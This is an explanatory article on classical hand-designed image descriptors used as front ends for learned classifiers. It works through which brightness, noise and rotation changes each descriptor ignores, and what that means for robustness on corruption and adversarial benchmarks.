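# Hand-designed image features as a front end for learned classifiers, and their effect on robustness

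## What is a hand-designed front end, and what counts as robustness?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "car" or "frog". Until about 2012, most of these programs worked in two stages. People wrote a formula that turned the picture into a list of numbers, such as the strength and direction of its edges, and a learning algorithm then worked out which numbers went with which label. Most classifiers today are neural networks that learn both stages from examples. A hand-designed front end is a first stage of the older kind, written by people and placed before a trained network. A classifier that combines the two is a hybrid. One reason to build hybrids is robustness, which means still giving the right label for pictures that differ from those the classifier was trained on.

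### One photograph, two inputs

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, uses images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. An edge map is a second grid computed from the photograph. The Canny edge detector, a classic method from 1986, makes a pixel white where the brightness changes sharply and black everywhere else. It turns a photograph of a car into an outline, without the car's colour or the shading on its doors.

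Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained the same type of network on both versions of CIFAR-10. Working from raw pixels, the network labelled 88.7% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Working from edge maps, it managed 49.0%. Borji then added faint noise to the test pictures, of a kind computed in many small steps to push a network towards a wrong answer. Accuracy from raw pixels collapsed to 1.8%, while accuracy from edge maps, freshly drawn from the noisy pictures, was 25.9%. With a cruder, single-step version of the noise, no stronger at any pixel, the raw pixels came out ahead again, by 35.9% to 25.8%. So the edge map cost about forty points at the outset, and whether it paid anything back depended on the noise. (Borji did not compute this noise through the edge detector, which probably flatters the edge map.)

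Random noise also shows up in an edge map, because edge detectors respond to differences between nearby pixels. They use convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds up the results at each position. The weights −1, 0, 1 give the right-hand neighbour minus the left-hand one. On a row of brightnesses 20, 20, 20, 200, 200, the output is 0 where the row is flat and 180 at the jump. But if every pixel has its own random error, the difference between two pixels has about 1.4 times as much error as either. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports the noise in each filter's output over a flat region, after scaling the filters to respond equally to a true edge. The standard deviation is 20.93 for the simple difference and 12.97 for the Sobel filter, which also averages over neighbouring rows. Canny's method smooths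 the picture before looking for edges, and keeps a weak edge only if it connects to a strong one.

However, noise that is easy to see in an edge map doesn't necessarily reduce a classifier's accuracy much. *Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise* (2025) used brain scans labelled "tumor" or "no tumor". The noise was more visible in the Canny edge maps than in the scans, but a network scored 86% on the noisy edge maps and 56% on the noisy scans.

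### From descriptors to end-to-end networks

People choose the weights of an edge detector by hand, while an algorithm chooses those of a trained classifier. The algorithm starts with more or less arbitrary weights. It then runs labelled pictures through the classifier, measures how wrong the answers are, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps many thousands of times. A convolutional neural network (CNN) stacks layers of learned convolutions, each working on the output of the layer before, and ends with one score per class.

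In the older pipeline, only the last step was learned. A hand-designed descriptor, such as the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which counts edge directions in small cells of the image, first turned the image into numbers. A support vector machine (SVM) then learned the boundary between classes that left the widest gap to the examples on either side. OpenMV's *What ML changed*, a guide for users of small programmable cameras, explains that a person designed the descriptor, the machine learned how to combine its numbers, and each new kind of target needed a new descriptor.

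That arrangement lost its dominance after 2012, when a CNN called AlexNet won the yearly contest on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, by a wide margin. A wide gap also appears on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) reduced each picture to 384 HOG numbers, and their linear SVM classified 41.3% of pictures correctly. AlexNet, which they trained further on CIFAR-10, reached 84%. They were studying attacks and did not try to maximize HOG's accuracy, but tuning looks unlikely to close a forty-point gap.

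Hsain and colleagues mention small devices, old installations that nobody wants to rebuild, and uses where someone has to be able to explain the decision as reasons to keep hand-designed features. A count of edge directions has a plain meaning, which the output of a network's twentieth layer usually lacks. Hand-designed features also help when the training set is small, because the network doesn't have to learn to detect edges from a few hundred examples.

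Researchers hope that hand-designed features will make classifiers robust because the formulas ignore some changes in an image. *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) says that HOG tolerates moderate changes in light and small distortions because it pools its counts over cells and then rescales them. Hsain and colleagues tested whether the same coarse counting would filter out adversarial noise, and in their experiments it did not.

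Sources also disagree about what networks learn without a hand-designed stage. OpenMV says their early layers learn to detect edges and textures anyway, because this makes the predictions match the labels. That would seem to make a hand-designed edge stage redundant. Le (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, argues that a single convolutional layer cannot represent edges properly and that popular networks capture them poorly. Le also found that networks with purpose-built edge-detecting units were more robust to colour noise. Both accounts can be right, because a filter that responds to edges also responds to other things, and it may work well enough on clean images but fail on altered ones.

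### Four ways of joining the two parts

Designers of hybrids have to decide where the hand-made numbers enter and whether the original pixels stay available.

```
Replace        picture -> edge map -> network -> label

Add channels   picture + edge map -> network -> label

Add a branch   picture -> network A -----------------+
               picture -> edge filters -> network B -+-> joint layers -> label

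Concatenate    picture -> network -> features -------+
               picture -> descriptor formulas -------+-> final classifier -> label
```

Replacement is the most drastic form, because the classifier cannot recover whatever the formula discards. EdgeNetRob, for example, trains its classifier on edge features alone. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023) reports that this kind of edge input can raise robustness but significantly lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A milder form keeps the pixels as input and replaces only the network's first layer with fixed or purpose-built filters.

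Adding channels means including the edge map as a fourth layer of numbers alongside the picture's red, green and blue layers. Borji's network scored 86.0% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures with this input, close to the 88.7% it reached from pixels alone.

In a parallel-branch design, separate networks process the pixels and the edge responses, and their outputs are combined near the end. *ODF-Net* (Patel, Kaphle and colleagues, 2026) computes the edge responses by applying 16 Sobel filters at different angles to a greyscale copy of the image. The filters stay fixed during training. Learned layers process the responses further, and a small block of joint layers combines them with the features of an ordinary CNN. Accuracy averaged over a standard set of degraded images was 75.97% when the two streams were combined late and 74.59% when they were combined earlier. It was about 72% when the edge branch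 only scaled the main network's features up or down, without passing on its own features.

Concatenation joins finished feature vectors just before the final classifier. Hsain and colleagues describe a system that Lal and colleagues built to diagnose diabetic eye disease. It concatenated HOG and two texture descriptors with features from a deep network, and reached 99.9% accuracy on adversarial images. Lal and colleagues also trained the system on adversarial images, so it is unclear how much the descriptors contributed to that accuracy.

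*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) is related but falls outside all four. It used edge maps, produced by a trained edge detector, only as extra training images. At test time the network received ordinary photographs, so it had no front end. The network relied more on shape than before but showed no consistent gain on degraded photographs.

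### Four kinds of test

A claim that a classifier is robust means little unless it specifies what the classifier is robust to. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between test images and training images, and four kinds of it matter for front ends.

The first is the common corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took ImageNet's validation pictures and degraded them by formula in 15 ways:

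- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set. This benchmark is called ImageNet-C, and CIFAR-10-C is a smaller counterpart. Researchers should not train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test how a classifier handles corruptions it has not seen in training.

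Natural or stylistic shift covers pictures that come from a different source, such as a new collection of photographs of the same classes, objects in unusual settings, or sketches and paintings in place of photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call only unmodified pictures "natural". They call altered pictures synthetic, including photographs that software has repainted in an artist's style. Across 204 ImageNet models, they found that robustness to synthetic shifts at best weakly predicted robustness to natural ones. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will perform on a new collection of photographs.

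Changes in lighting or equipment are a narrower case. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists both among the conditions that drift while a system is in use. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a model trained on daytime images may have to work at dusk. These changes alter the pixel values recorded for the same kinds of objects. Hand-designed descriptors should be most likely to improve robustness here, because several are designed to ignore overall brightness.

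Adversarial perturbations differ in kind from the other three, because someone computes them to make a particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast in two formulas. For a classifier $f$, a picture $x$ with label $y$, and a corruption $c$ from a set $C$, corruption robustness is an average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

while adversarial robustness is a minimum over all small changes $\delta$ within a budget $b$,

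$$\min_{\|\delta\|<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y).$$

A front end can perform well on average across image perturbations but badly in the worst case, because an attacker needs only one direction in which the descriptor is sensitive.

### Scores that do not compare

The simplest summary of a corruption test is mean corruption accuracy, the share of correct labels averaged over all 15 corruptions and five severities. Subtract it from 100 and the result is an error rate, which Patel and colleagues call mean corruption error, or mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich had already given that name to something else. They divide a classifier's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's errors on the same corruption,

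$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at severity $s$, and average the 15 ratios. AlexNet scores 100 by construction.

ResNet-50, a deeper and later CNN than AlexNet, scores 80 on Gaussian noise and 57 on brightness in the benchmark's results. These scores are percentages of AlexNet's error rates. The benchmark's earlier version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), reports that AlexNet mislabels 88.6% of the noisy pictures and 56.5% of the brightened ones, so ResNet-50's plain error rates are roughly 71% and 32%. Dividing by AlexNet's error rates also makes a point of error on brightness count more than one and a half times as much as a point on Gaussian noise. A front end that helps with noise and hurts elsewhere can therefore look better or worse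 depending on whether errors are divided this way.

The two versions of mCE can't be compared directly. ResNet-18 has an mCE of 29.84 in Patel and colleagues' results and 84.7 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's, but the first is the average percentage of wrong answers on small CIFAR images, and the second is a percentage of AlexNet's errors on ImageNet. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) avoids confusion by reporting both the plain average and the normalised one.

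Measures of robustness differ in how they treat accuracy on clean pictures. Taori and colleagues imagine a model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the shifted pictures, even though it loses more accuracy. Adhikarla and colleagues define robustness as consistency alone, so a model that is equally bad everywhere counts as robust. By that definition, Borji's edge-map network was more robust than the raw-pixel network even under the single-step noise, because it lost 23 points rather than 53, although it gave fewer correct answers. Hendrycks and Dietterich offer a "relative" version of mCE that subtracts clean errors first, and Taori and colleagues prefer "effective robustness", the accuracy under shift beyond what clean accuracy would predict. When a front end lowers clean accuracy, studies need to report both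 the drop under shift and the final score.

### What a fixed formula can and cannot do

There is a simple argument that front ends of this kind should be useless. Suppose a formula computes a descriptor $z$ from a picture $x$. Anything a classifier can do with $z$, another classifier can do with $x$, by computing $z$ first. So the best possible classifier on pixels is at least as accurate as the best possible classifier on the descriptor. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove this for two classes and connect it with a basic result of information theory, the data processing inequality,

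$$I(x;y)\ \ge\ I(z;y).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. An edge map contains no information about the label $y$ that wasn't already in the photograph.

The argument is correct, but "best possible" carries a lot of weight in it. Such a classifier knows the true probability of every label for every picture. Real classifiers estimate from a limited number of examples, and Turgeman and Tirer show that this leaves room for preprocessing. Their model has two classes in the form of round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, and a classifier that estimates the centre of each cloud from $N$ examples and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. The probability of error is approximately

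$$Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)\frac1N+\frac{d}{4S}\cdot\frac1{N^2}+1}}\right),$$

where $S$ measures how far apart the clouds lie relative to their width and $Q$ is the upper tail of the normal curve. Now project the points onto $k$ dimensions, fewer than $d$, in a way that keeps the centres equally far apart. The formula stays the same with $k$ in place of $d$, and the error falls for every finite $N$. With $S=2.25$ and 100 examples per class, going from 2,000 dimensions to 1,000 lowers the error from about 26% to about 20%. With unlimited examples both versions reach the same 6.7%, and the advantage is gone.

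This projection keeps everything that separates the classes, but an edge map may lose some of it, as the drop from 88.7% to 49.0% in Borji's experiment shows.

The theorem also assumes that training and test pictures come from the same source. Under distribution shift, a classifier may rely on something that was informative in training but is misleading at test time, and a front end that deletes it prevents this. Processing that brings test pictures closer to the training pictures also helps a classifier that is already trained, which Turgeman and Tirer consider too obvious to need a theorem. However, in *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (2016), smoothing pictures before a CNN made it more robust to noise but less accurate on clean pictures. Adding noise during training also reduced accuracy on clean pictures, but it greatly improved accuracy on noisy ones, with no filter at test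 time.

A deterministic front end can therefore help in two ways. It can discard harmful variation, or it can change what is easy for the back end, the trained part behind it, to learn. Only a front end that replaces the pixels is sure to discard anything. If the pixels remain available, as they do with extra channels or a parallel branch, the network still has all the original information and could in principle ignore the edges. Any benefit must then come through training. Patel and colleagues' hybrid matched an ordinary ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and beat it by 5.81 points on corrupted ones. A change in what the network learned would explain that, but so might the removal of the ResNet's last stage, which made room for the edge branch. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the shortened network without the branch.

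The two mechanisms should produce different results. If the front end helps by discarding detail, the gains should appear on the image changes that the descriptor ignores, and tasks that depend on the deleted detail should suffer. If it helps by making learning easier, the gains should shrink as training data grows, at least when there is no shift. Turgeman and Tirer saw such a pattern when they cleaned up noisy CIFAR-10 pictures before classifying them. The benefit rose at first with the number of labelled examples, then declined.

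## Which image changes does each classical descriptor ignore?

You can work out from a classical descriptor's formula which image changes it ignores. A descriptor $D$ is invariant to a change $T$ if $D(T(x))=D(x)$ for every image $x$. A classifier that receives only $D(x)$ therefore cannot separate two classes that differ only by $T$.

Two changes serve as test cases below. The first is a change of brightness and contrast, which replaces every pixel value $x$ with $ax+b$, where the gain $a$ is positive and the offset $b$ can have either sign. The second is noise, which adds an independent random error with standard deviation $s$ to every pixel.

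### Sobel gradients

The Sobel filter for vertical edges is a convolution with the weights

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which gives a number $g_x$ at each pixel. The same grid on its side gives $g_y$, the change from top to bottom. Together they make a gradient with strength $\sqrt{g_x^2+g_y^2}$ and a direction that depends only on the signs and the ratio of the two numbers. The weights add up to zero, so an offset $b$ disappears. A gain $a$ multiplies both numbers by $a$, so the strength changes and the direction doesn't.

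At a vertical step of height $h$, the right-hand column is brighter than the left-hand one by $h$ in all three rows, so the response is $(1+2+1)h=4h$. *Histogram Layers for Neural "Engineered" Features* (Peeples, Al Kharsa and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sum to find the largest response a Sobel filter can give. The squares of the weights add up to 12, so the response to noise alone has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{12}\,s$, or about $3.46s$.

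A step of 10 gray levels in noise of 10 gives a signal of 40 against noise of about 35. A program that marks every pixel where $|g_x|$ exceeds 40 will mark about half of the pixels along the step and about a quarter of the pixels in flat areas. Most pictures have far more flat pixels than edge pixels, so the step is barely visible among the false marks.

Smoothing the image before applying the Sobel filter, by replacing each pixel with the average of its 3×3 patch, reduces the step's response to 26.7 but reduces the noise further, to 13.3. A threshold set at the step's response then marks about 5% of flat pixels instead of 25%.

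Smoothing also makes fine detail harder to distinguish from noise. A bright line one pixel wide and 10 levels high gives a response of 40 on either side of it, the same as the step, but only 13.3 after smoothing. The signal-to-noise ratio rises from 1.15 to 2.0 for the step but falls from 1.15 to 1.0 for the line.

### Canny's trade-off

Canny (1986) formalized this trade-off in *A Computational Approach to Edge Detection*. He looked for the filter that would best find a step in random noise, scoring each filter on the signal-to-noise ratio at the edge and on how close the marked position falls to the true one. Stretching a filter to $w$ times its width multiplies the first score by $\sqrt{w}$ and divides the second by $\sqrt{w}$, so changing the width cannot improve both. For example, a filter four times as wide doubles the signal-to-noise ratio but also doubles the typical error in position.

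With only those two scores, the best filter subtracts the average on one side from the average on the other. It tends to produce several peaks around one noisy step, so Canny also required each edge to give a single response. The resulting filter looks much like the slope of a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve. Canny used the Gaussian version in his experiments. Its product of the two scores is about 20% lower, but it takes much less computation in two dimensions.

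The complete detector works as follows:

1. Smooth the picture with a Gaussian.
2. Compute the strength and direction of the gradient at every pixel.
3. Keep a pixel only where the strength peaks along the gradient direction, which thins each edge to a line.
4. Estimate the noise from the filter's own output.
5. Apply two thresholds. Where a contour exceeds the high one at any point, keep all of the connected stretch that exceeds the low one.

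The last step prevents what Canny calls streaking. If a contour's strength is right at a single threshold, slight noise pushes it below about half the time and breaks the line into dashes.

An edge map ignores an offset, because gradients do. Whether it ignores a gain depends on the thresholds. Canny estimates the noise from a low percentile of the filter's output, since edges produce a few large values and noise produces many small ones. If the thresholds follow that estimate, a gain multiplies edges, noise and thresholds alike, and the map stays the same. If someone types in fixed thresholds, halving the contrast deletes every edge that was less than twice as strong as it needed to be. (Taking the photograph in dimmer light is a different matter. The signal falls, but the camera's noise doesn't fall in proportion, and no choice of threshold restores the ratio.)

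Noise and texture both cause false edges. Canny's analysis treats texture as a kind of noise, which is reasonable for finding a dog's outline but not for identifying its breed. He also notes that scratches, cracks and print often leave lines only one or two pixels wide, too small for even his narrowest edge filter, so he designed a separate filter for them. The finished edge map discards colour, shading and the strength of each edge that passed the thresholds, so an evenly lit ball and a flat disc can have the same map.

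### Counting edge directions: HOG

An edge map records where every edge is, so moving an object by two pixels changes many of the map's entries. Histograms of edge directions are less sensitive to such shifts. Peeples and colleagues describe a simple kind, the edge histogram descriptor. It applies Sobel filters in eight directions and counts each pixel under the direction with the strongest response, or under "no edge" if no response reaches a threshold. The threshold makes the descriptor sensitive to contrast, because raising the contrast moves pixels out of the "no edge" group.

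HOG has no such threshold. It divides the picture into cells, and each pixel adds its gradient strength $m(p)$ to the bin for its gradient direction $\theta(p)$. For cell $c$ and bin $k$,

$$h_c(k)=\sum_{p\in c} m(p)\,\mathbf{1}[\theta(p)\in\text{bin }k],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. HOG then joins the histograms of neighbouring cells into a block vector $v$ and rescales it, commonly as

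$$\hat v=\frac{v}{\sqrt{\|v\|^2+\varepsilon^2}},$$

with a small constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero. Hsain and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and used cells of 8 by 8 pixels with six directions. That makes 64 cells and 384 numbers. With overlapping blocks of 2 by 2 cells, the count rises to 1,176, because most cells appear in four blocks.

Changing $x$ to $ax+b$ multiplies every gradient by $a$, and the offset $b$ disappears. Gradient directions stay the same, so $v$ becomes $av$, and dividing by the length cancels $a$ as long as $\varepsilon$ is small. For example, a block with votes of 30 and 40 in two bins and none elsewhere has length 50, so its rescaled votes are 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling the contrast changes the votes to 60 and 80 and the length to 100, so the rescaled votes stay the same.

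HOG cancels lighting changes separately in each block, so the light only has to be nearly even within a block. A shadow with a sharp border is not cancelled, because HOG counts the border like any other gradient. A nonlinear brightness change, such as a camera's tone curve, scales each gradient by the slope of the curve at that brightness. Gradient directions stay nearly the same on a pixel grid, but the relative weights of votes from dark and bright parts of a block change.

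Rescaling can amplify noise in flat areas. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, votes of 0.3 and 0.4, a hundredth of the earlier ones, also become 0.6 and 0.8, so a patch of clear sky with a trace of noise can produce a vector as long as one from a picket fence. Setting $\varepsilon=1$ reduces the faint votes to about 0.27 and 0.36 and barely changes the strong ones, but it makes the invariance to gain inexact.

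Summing gradient magnitudes over a cell doesn't cancel noise, because magnitudes are never negative. With Sobel gradients and noise with a standard deviation of 10 gray levels, a pixel in a flat area adds an average vote of about 43, more than the 40 from a noise-free step edge of 10 levels. These votes are spread across all orientations, so they flatten the histogram.

HOG tolerates shifts much smaller than a cell, but not large rotations. If six bins cover 180 degrees, rotating the image by 30 degrees moves every vote into the next bin. HOG also discards absolute contrast, the exact position of edges within a cell and, if the image is grayscale, all colour.

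### Local binary patterns

LBP drops gradient strength altogether. Ojala, Pietikäinen and Mäenpää, in *Gray Scale and Rotation Invariant Texture Classification with Local Binary Patterns*, begin with a centre pixel $g_0$ and its eight neighbours $g_1,\dots,g_8$, numbered around a circle. They subtract the centre from each neighbour, which removes any offset. Then they keep only the sign of each difference, which removes any gain, and pack the eight signs into one number:

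$$\mathrm{LBP}=\sum_{i=1}^{8}\mathbf{1}[g_i-g_0\ge 0]\;2^{\,i-1}.$$

The code lies between 0 and 255, and the descriptor is a histogram of the codes over all pixels. Here is the calculation for one pixel, with two alterations:

| Case | Centre | Neighbours | Bits | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 60, 55, 52, 48, 40, 45, 49, 58 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 | 1+2+4+128 = 135 |
| Every value becomes $1.5x+10$ | 85 | 100, 92.5, 88, 82, 70, 77.5, 83.5, 97 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 | 135 |
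| Only the centre rises, by 3 | 53 | 60, 55, 52, 48, 40, 45, 49, 58 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 1+2+128 = 131 |

A local binary pattern (LBP) code depends only on which neighbours are at least as bright as the centre pixel. Any strictly increasing change of gray levels, linear or not, preserves that order, so LBP tolerates more gray-level changes than HOG does. For example, raising the contrast by half and adding 10 levels leaves the code the same, but changing one pixel by three levels can change it.

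"Strictly" matters because clipping can change the code. Multiplying the original values by 6 and cutting them off at 255, as an overexposed photograph does, sets the centre and seven of its neighbours to 255. Ties count as 1, so the code jumps from 135 to 239. Interpolation causes a smaller problem. Ojala and colleagues place the diagonal neighbours on the circle, so their values have to be estimated between pixels. A change of the form $ax+b$ gives the same result whether it is applied before or after this estimate. A nonlinear change can give slightly different results, which can flip a bit if the neighbour and centre were nearly tied.

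Rotating the image moves the neighbours around the circle, so a quarter turn anticlockwise changes the example's code from 135 to 30. To cancel this, Ojala and colleagues shift the eight bits around the circle until the number is as small as possible, which gives 15 for both. This leaves 36 different patterns. They keep the nine "uniform" patterns separate, in which the bits change between 0 and 1 at most twice around the circle, and pool the other 27. In one set of texture pictures, the nine uniform patterns covered about 91% of all pixels, and the example's pattern of four adjacent 1s covered about a quarter. On a test with rotated textures, pooling lowered the error from 39.2% to 25.5%, and using 16 neighbours instead of eight lowered it to 8.0%.

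LBP discards contrast, so it encodes neighbours of 51 and 200 identically when the centre pixel is 50. Ojala and colleagues note that rotation affects the local pattern but not the contrast, while a change of gray levels affects only the contrast. For stable lighting, they suggest adding the variance of the neighbours as a second measure, which restores contrast information but also sensitivity to gain.

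Noise does the most damage where neighbouring pixels are nearly equal. If two pixels truly differ by $d$, noise reverses their order with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-|d|}{\sqrt2\,s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. In the example, noise of a single gray level is enough to flip the bit for the neighbour at 49 about 24% of the time, and the bits for those at 48 and 52 about 8% of the time each. Alimoussa and El Kaid (2026), in *FLEX-LBP*, study a set of textures where neighbouring pixels differ by 4.3 levels on average and the added noise has a standard deviation of 5.1, with severe results for plain LBP. Two pixels 4.3 levels apart swap order about 28% of the time under such noise, although it is hardly visible to the eye.

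### Medians before comparisons

*Median Robust Extended Local Binary Pattern for Texture Classification* (Liu, Lao and colleagues, 2016) compares the medians of small regions instead of single pixels as a remedy. The median of a 3×3 patch is the fifth of its nine values in order of size. If each pixel has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, the median has a standard deviation of about $0.41s$, slightly more than the mean's $0.33s$. Noise with $s = 5.1$ has a 28% chance of reversing the order of two pixels whose clean values are 4.3 levels apart. The chance falls to about 7% for two non-overlapping patches whose clean medians differ by the same amount.

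The median has two advantages over the average. First, isolated wrong pixels hardly affect it. If eight pixels are at 50 and a faulty one is at 255, the median is 50 and the average is 73. Second, it preserves LBP's invariance to increasing changes of gray level, such as tone curves. These changes keep the nine values in the same order, so the same pixel remains the median. Averaging preserves the invariance only for changes of the form $ax+b$.

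Medians, however, remove thin lines that averages would only weaken. A straight line one pixel wide fills at most three of the nine pixels in a patch, so the median takes the background value, while an average would keep up to a third of the line's contrast. Alimoussa and El Kaid measured this effect on a collection of wood flooring images, where fine grain separates the classes. Sampling medians lowered the accuracy of their fixed descriptor by 7.01 points there, compared with an average of 1.55 points over six collections.

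### Gabor filters

Gabor filters reduce noise in another way, by averaging over a larger area while looking for a particular pattern. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, write the filter as

$$G_\theta(x,y)=e^{-\sigma^2(x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2)}\cos(\lambda x'+\psi),$$

$$x'=x\cos\theta-y\sin\theta,\qquad y'=x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta.$$

The cosine produces stripes, and the exponential is a window that fades them out away from the centre. The angle $\theta$ rotates the stripes, $\lambda$ sets how closely they are packed (one period is $2\pi/\lambda$ pixels), and $\psi$ shifts them sideways. In this notation a larger $\sigma$ means a narrower window, and $\gamma$ stretches or squeezes the window along the stripes. Part of the appeal is biological. Pérez and colleagues cite Hubel and Wiesel's finding that single cells in an animal's visual cortex respond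 to wave patterns at particular angles.

A Gabor filter ignores an offset only if its weights sum to zero. The weights of the sine version ($\psi=\pi/2$) do, but those of the cosine version ($\psi=0$) sum to a fraction $e^{-\lambda^2/4\sigma^2}$ of the window's total weight. This fraction is 78% at $\lambda=\sigma$, where the filter mostly measures brightness, and 2% at $\lambda=4\sigma$, where the central part of the window holds a little more than one period. A gain multiplies the output by $a$, as with Sobel, and nothing in the formula cancels it.

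The output also depends on where the stripes begin. Shifting the image by half a period turns a positive response negative. The usual fix is to square the outputs of the sine and cosine versions of the filter and add them. For uniform stripes, the two outputs vary as $\sin\varphi$ and $\cos\varphi$ with the position $\varphi$ of the stripes, so the sum of squares stays constant. The scattering transform repeats a similar step over several layers.

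For matching stripes of amplitude $A$ and a round window, the signal-to-noise ratio is about $\sqrt{\pi}\,A/(\sigma s)$. With $\sigma=0.25$, the window falls to about 37% of its peak height four pixels from the centre. Stripes of amplitude 10 in noise of 10 then give a ratio of about 7, compared with 1.15 for the Sobel filter at a step of 10. Doubling the window's width doubles both the ratio and the uncertainty about where the stripes are, a trade-off similar to Canny's.

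A Gabor filter largely ignores slow shading and detail much finer than its stripes. It also misses texture at other angles and widths, so designers use banks of filters that cover a range of both. Blur weakens the responses of filters with fine stripes first. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of two pixels leaves about 14% of the response to stripes with a period of 6.3 pixels, and almost none of the response to stripes half as wide.

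### Co-occurrence measures

Another way to describe texture is to count how often each pair of gray levels occurs side by side. Haralick, Dinstein and Shanmugam (1973) used such measures to identify what images showed, with an accuracy of 89% on microscope photographs, 82% on aerial photographs and 83% on satellite images. In materials testing, texture measures help track how mechanical and thermal stress change a material's fine structure, according to *Scaling laws for Haralick texture features of linear gradients*.

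The method fixes a direction and a distance, for example one pixel to the right. It then counts how often a pixel of level $i$ has a neighbour of level $j$ and divides by the number of pairs to get proportions $p(i,j)$. Three of the measures that summarise this table are

$$\text{energy}=\sum_{i,j}p(i,j)^2,\qquad \text{contrast}=\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2p(i,j),$$

$$\text{entropy}=-\sum_{i,j}p(i,j)\log p(i,j).$$

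In an image of vertical stripes two pixels wide, alternating between levels 10 and 20, half of the horizontally adjacent pairs lie within a stripe and half cross a border. If pairs are counted in both orders, each of the four combinations of levels has a share of one quarter, so the energy is 0.25 and the contrast is 50. Adding 30 to every pixel changes neither number. Doubling every pixel leaves the energy unchanged but raises the contrast to 200, because multiplying pixel values by $a$ multiplies contrast by $a^2$. Energy and entropy depend only on how often each pair occurs, not on the levels themselves, so even turning the image into its negative would leave them unchanged.

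Vertical pixel pairs in the same picture never cross a border. Their energy is 0.5 and their contrast is 0, which shows how strongly the measures depend on direction. Averaging over the four directions between adjacent pixels removes part of this dependence.

In practice, software first sorts the pixels into a smaller number of levels. EBImage, an image-processing package, uses 32 levels by default, according to RNotes' *EBImage*, so each level spans eight values on a scale from 0 to 255. Fixed boundaries between levels break the invariance. Stripes at 10 and 14 both fall between 8 and 15, so the texture disappears and the energy is 1. Adding 3 to every pixel moves the stripes to 13 and 17, which fall in different levels, so the texture reappears and the energy drops to 0.25. Setting the boundaries so that each level holds the same number of pixels avoids this, because the boundaries then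 move with the pixel values under any brightness change that preserves the order of those values.

Independent noise with standard deviation $s$ in each pixel adds $2s^2$ to the contrast measure, which is the expected squared difference between two pixels, whatever the image. Noise with $s = 10$ therefore raises the contrast of the striped picture from 50 to about 250, and only about a fifth of that comes from the stripes.

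### Colour histograms and gray-world normalisation

A colour histogram divides the range of colours into bins and counts the pixels in each one. Eight steps for each of red, green and blue give 512 bins. The histogram doesn't record where pixels are, so shuffling them at random leaves it unchanged. It therefore ignores rotation and the position of an object, but a zebra and a chessboard can have similar histograms.

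A change of light upsets it, because a warmer lamp moves pixels into redder bins. Gray-world normalisation, which Alimoussa and El Kaid trace to Buchsbaum's work of 1980, divides each colour channel by its average over the picture. If the light multiplies the red channel by a gain $a_R$, then

$$\frac{a_R R(p)}{\operatorname{mean}(a_R R)}=\frac{R(p)}{\operatorname{mean}(R)},$$

and the gain cancels. For example, a red value of 120 in a picture with a red average of 80 becomes 1.5. Under a lamp that makes every red value 25% larger, the same pixel has 150 against an average of 100, which is again 1.5.

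Dividing by the channel average does not cancel an offset added to every pixel. For example, a pixel of 120 in a channel that averages 80 gives 1.5, but if haze adds 40 to every pixel, the result is 160 divided by 120, or 1.33. A single average also cannot correct uneven light, such as a scene that is half in sun and half in shade. Ojala and colleagues raise the same objection to another method that adjusts a whole picture at once. Noise with an average of zero barely affects the channel average, though it still changes individual pixels.

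Gray-world normalisation has no effect on an LBP that works within a single colour channel, because gains don't change its codes. It matters for versions that compare channels with each other. For example, a red value of 100 is below a green value of 110, but a 25% gain in red raises it to 125 and flips the bit. Alimoussa and El Kaid's descriptor includes such comparisons, and dividing each channel by its average keeps the gain from flipping the bit.

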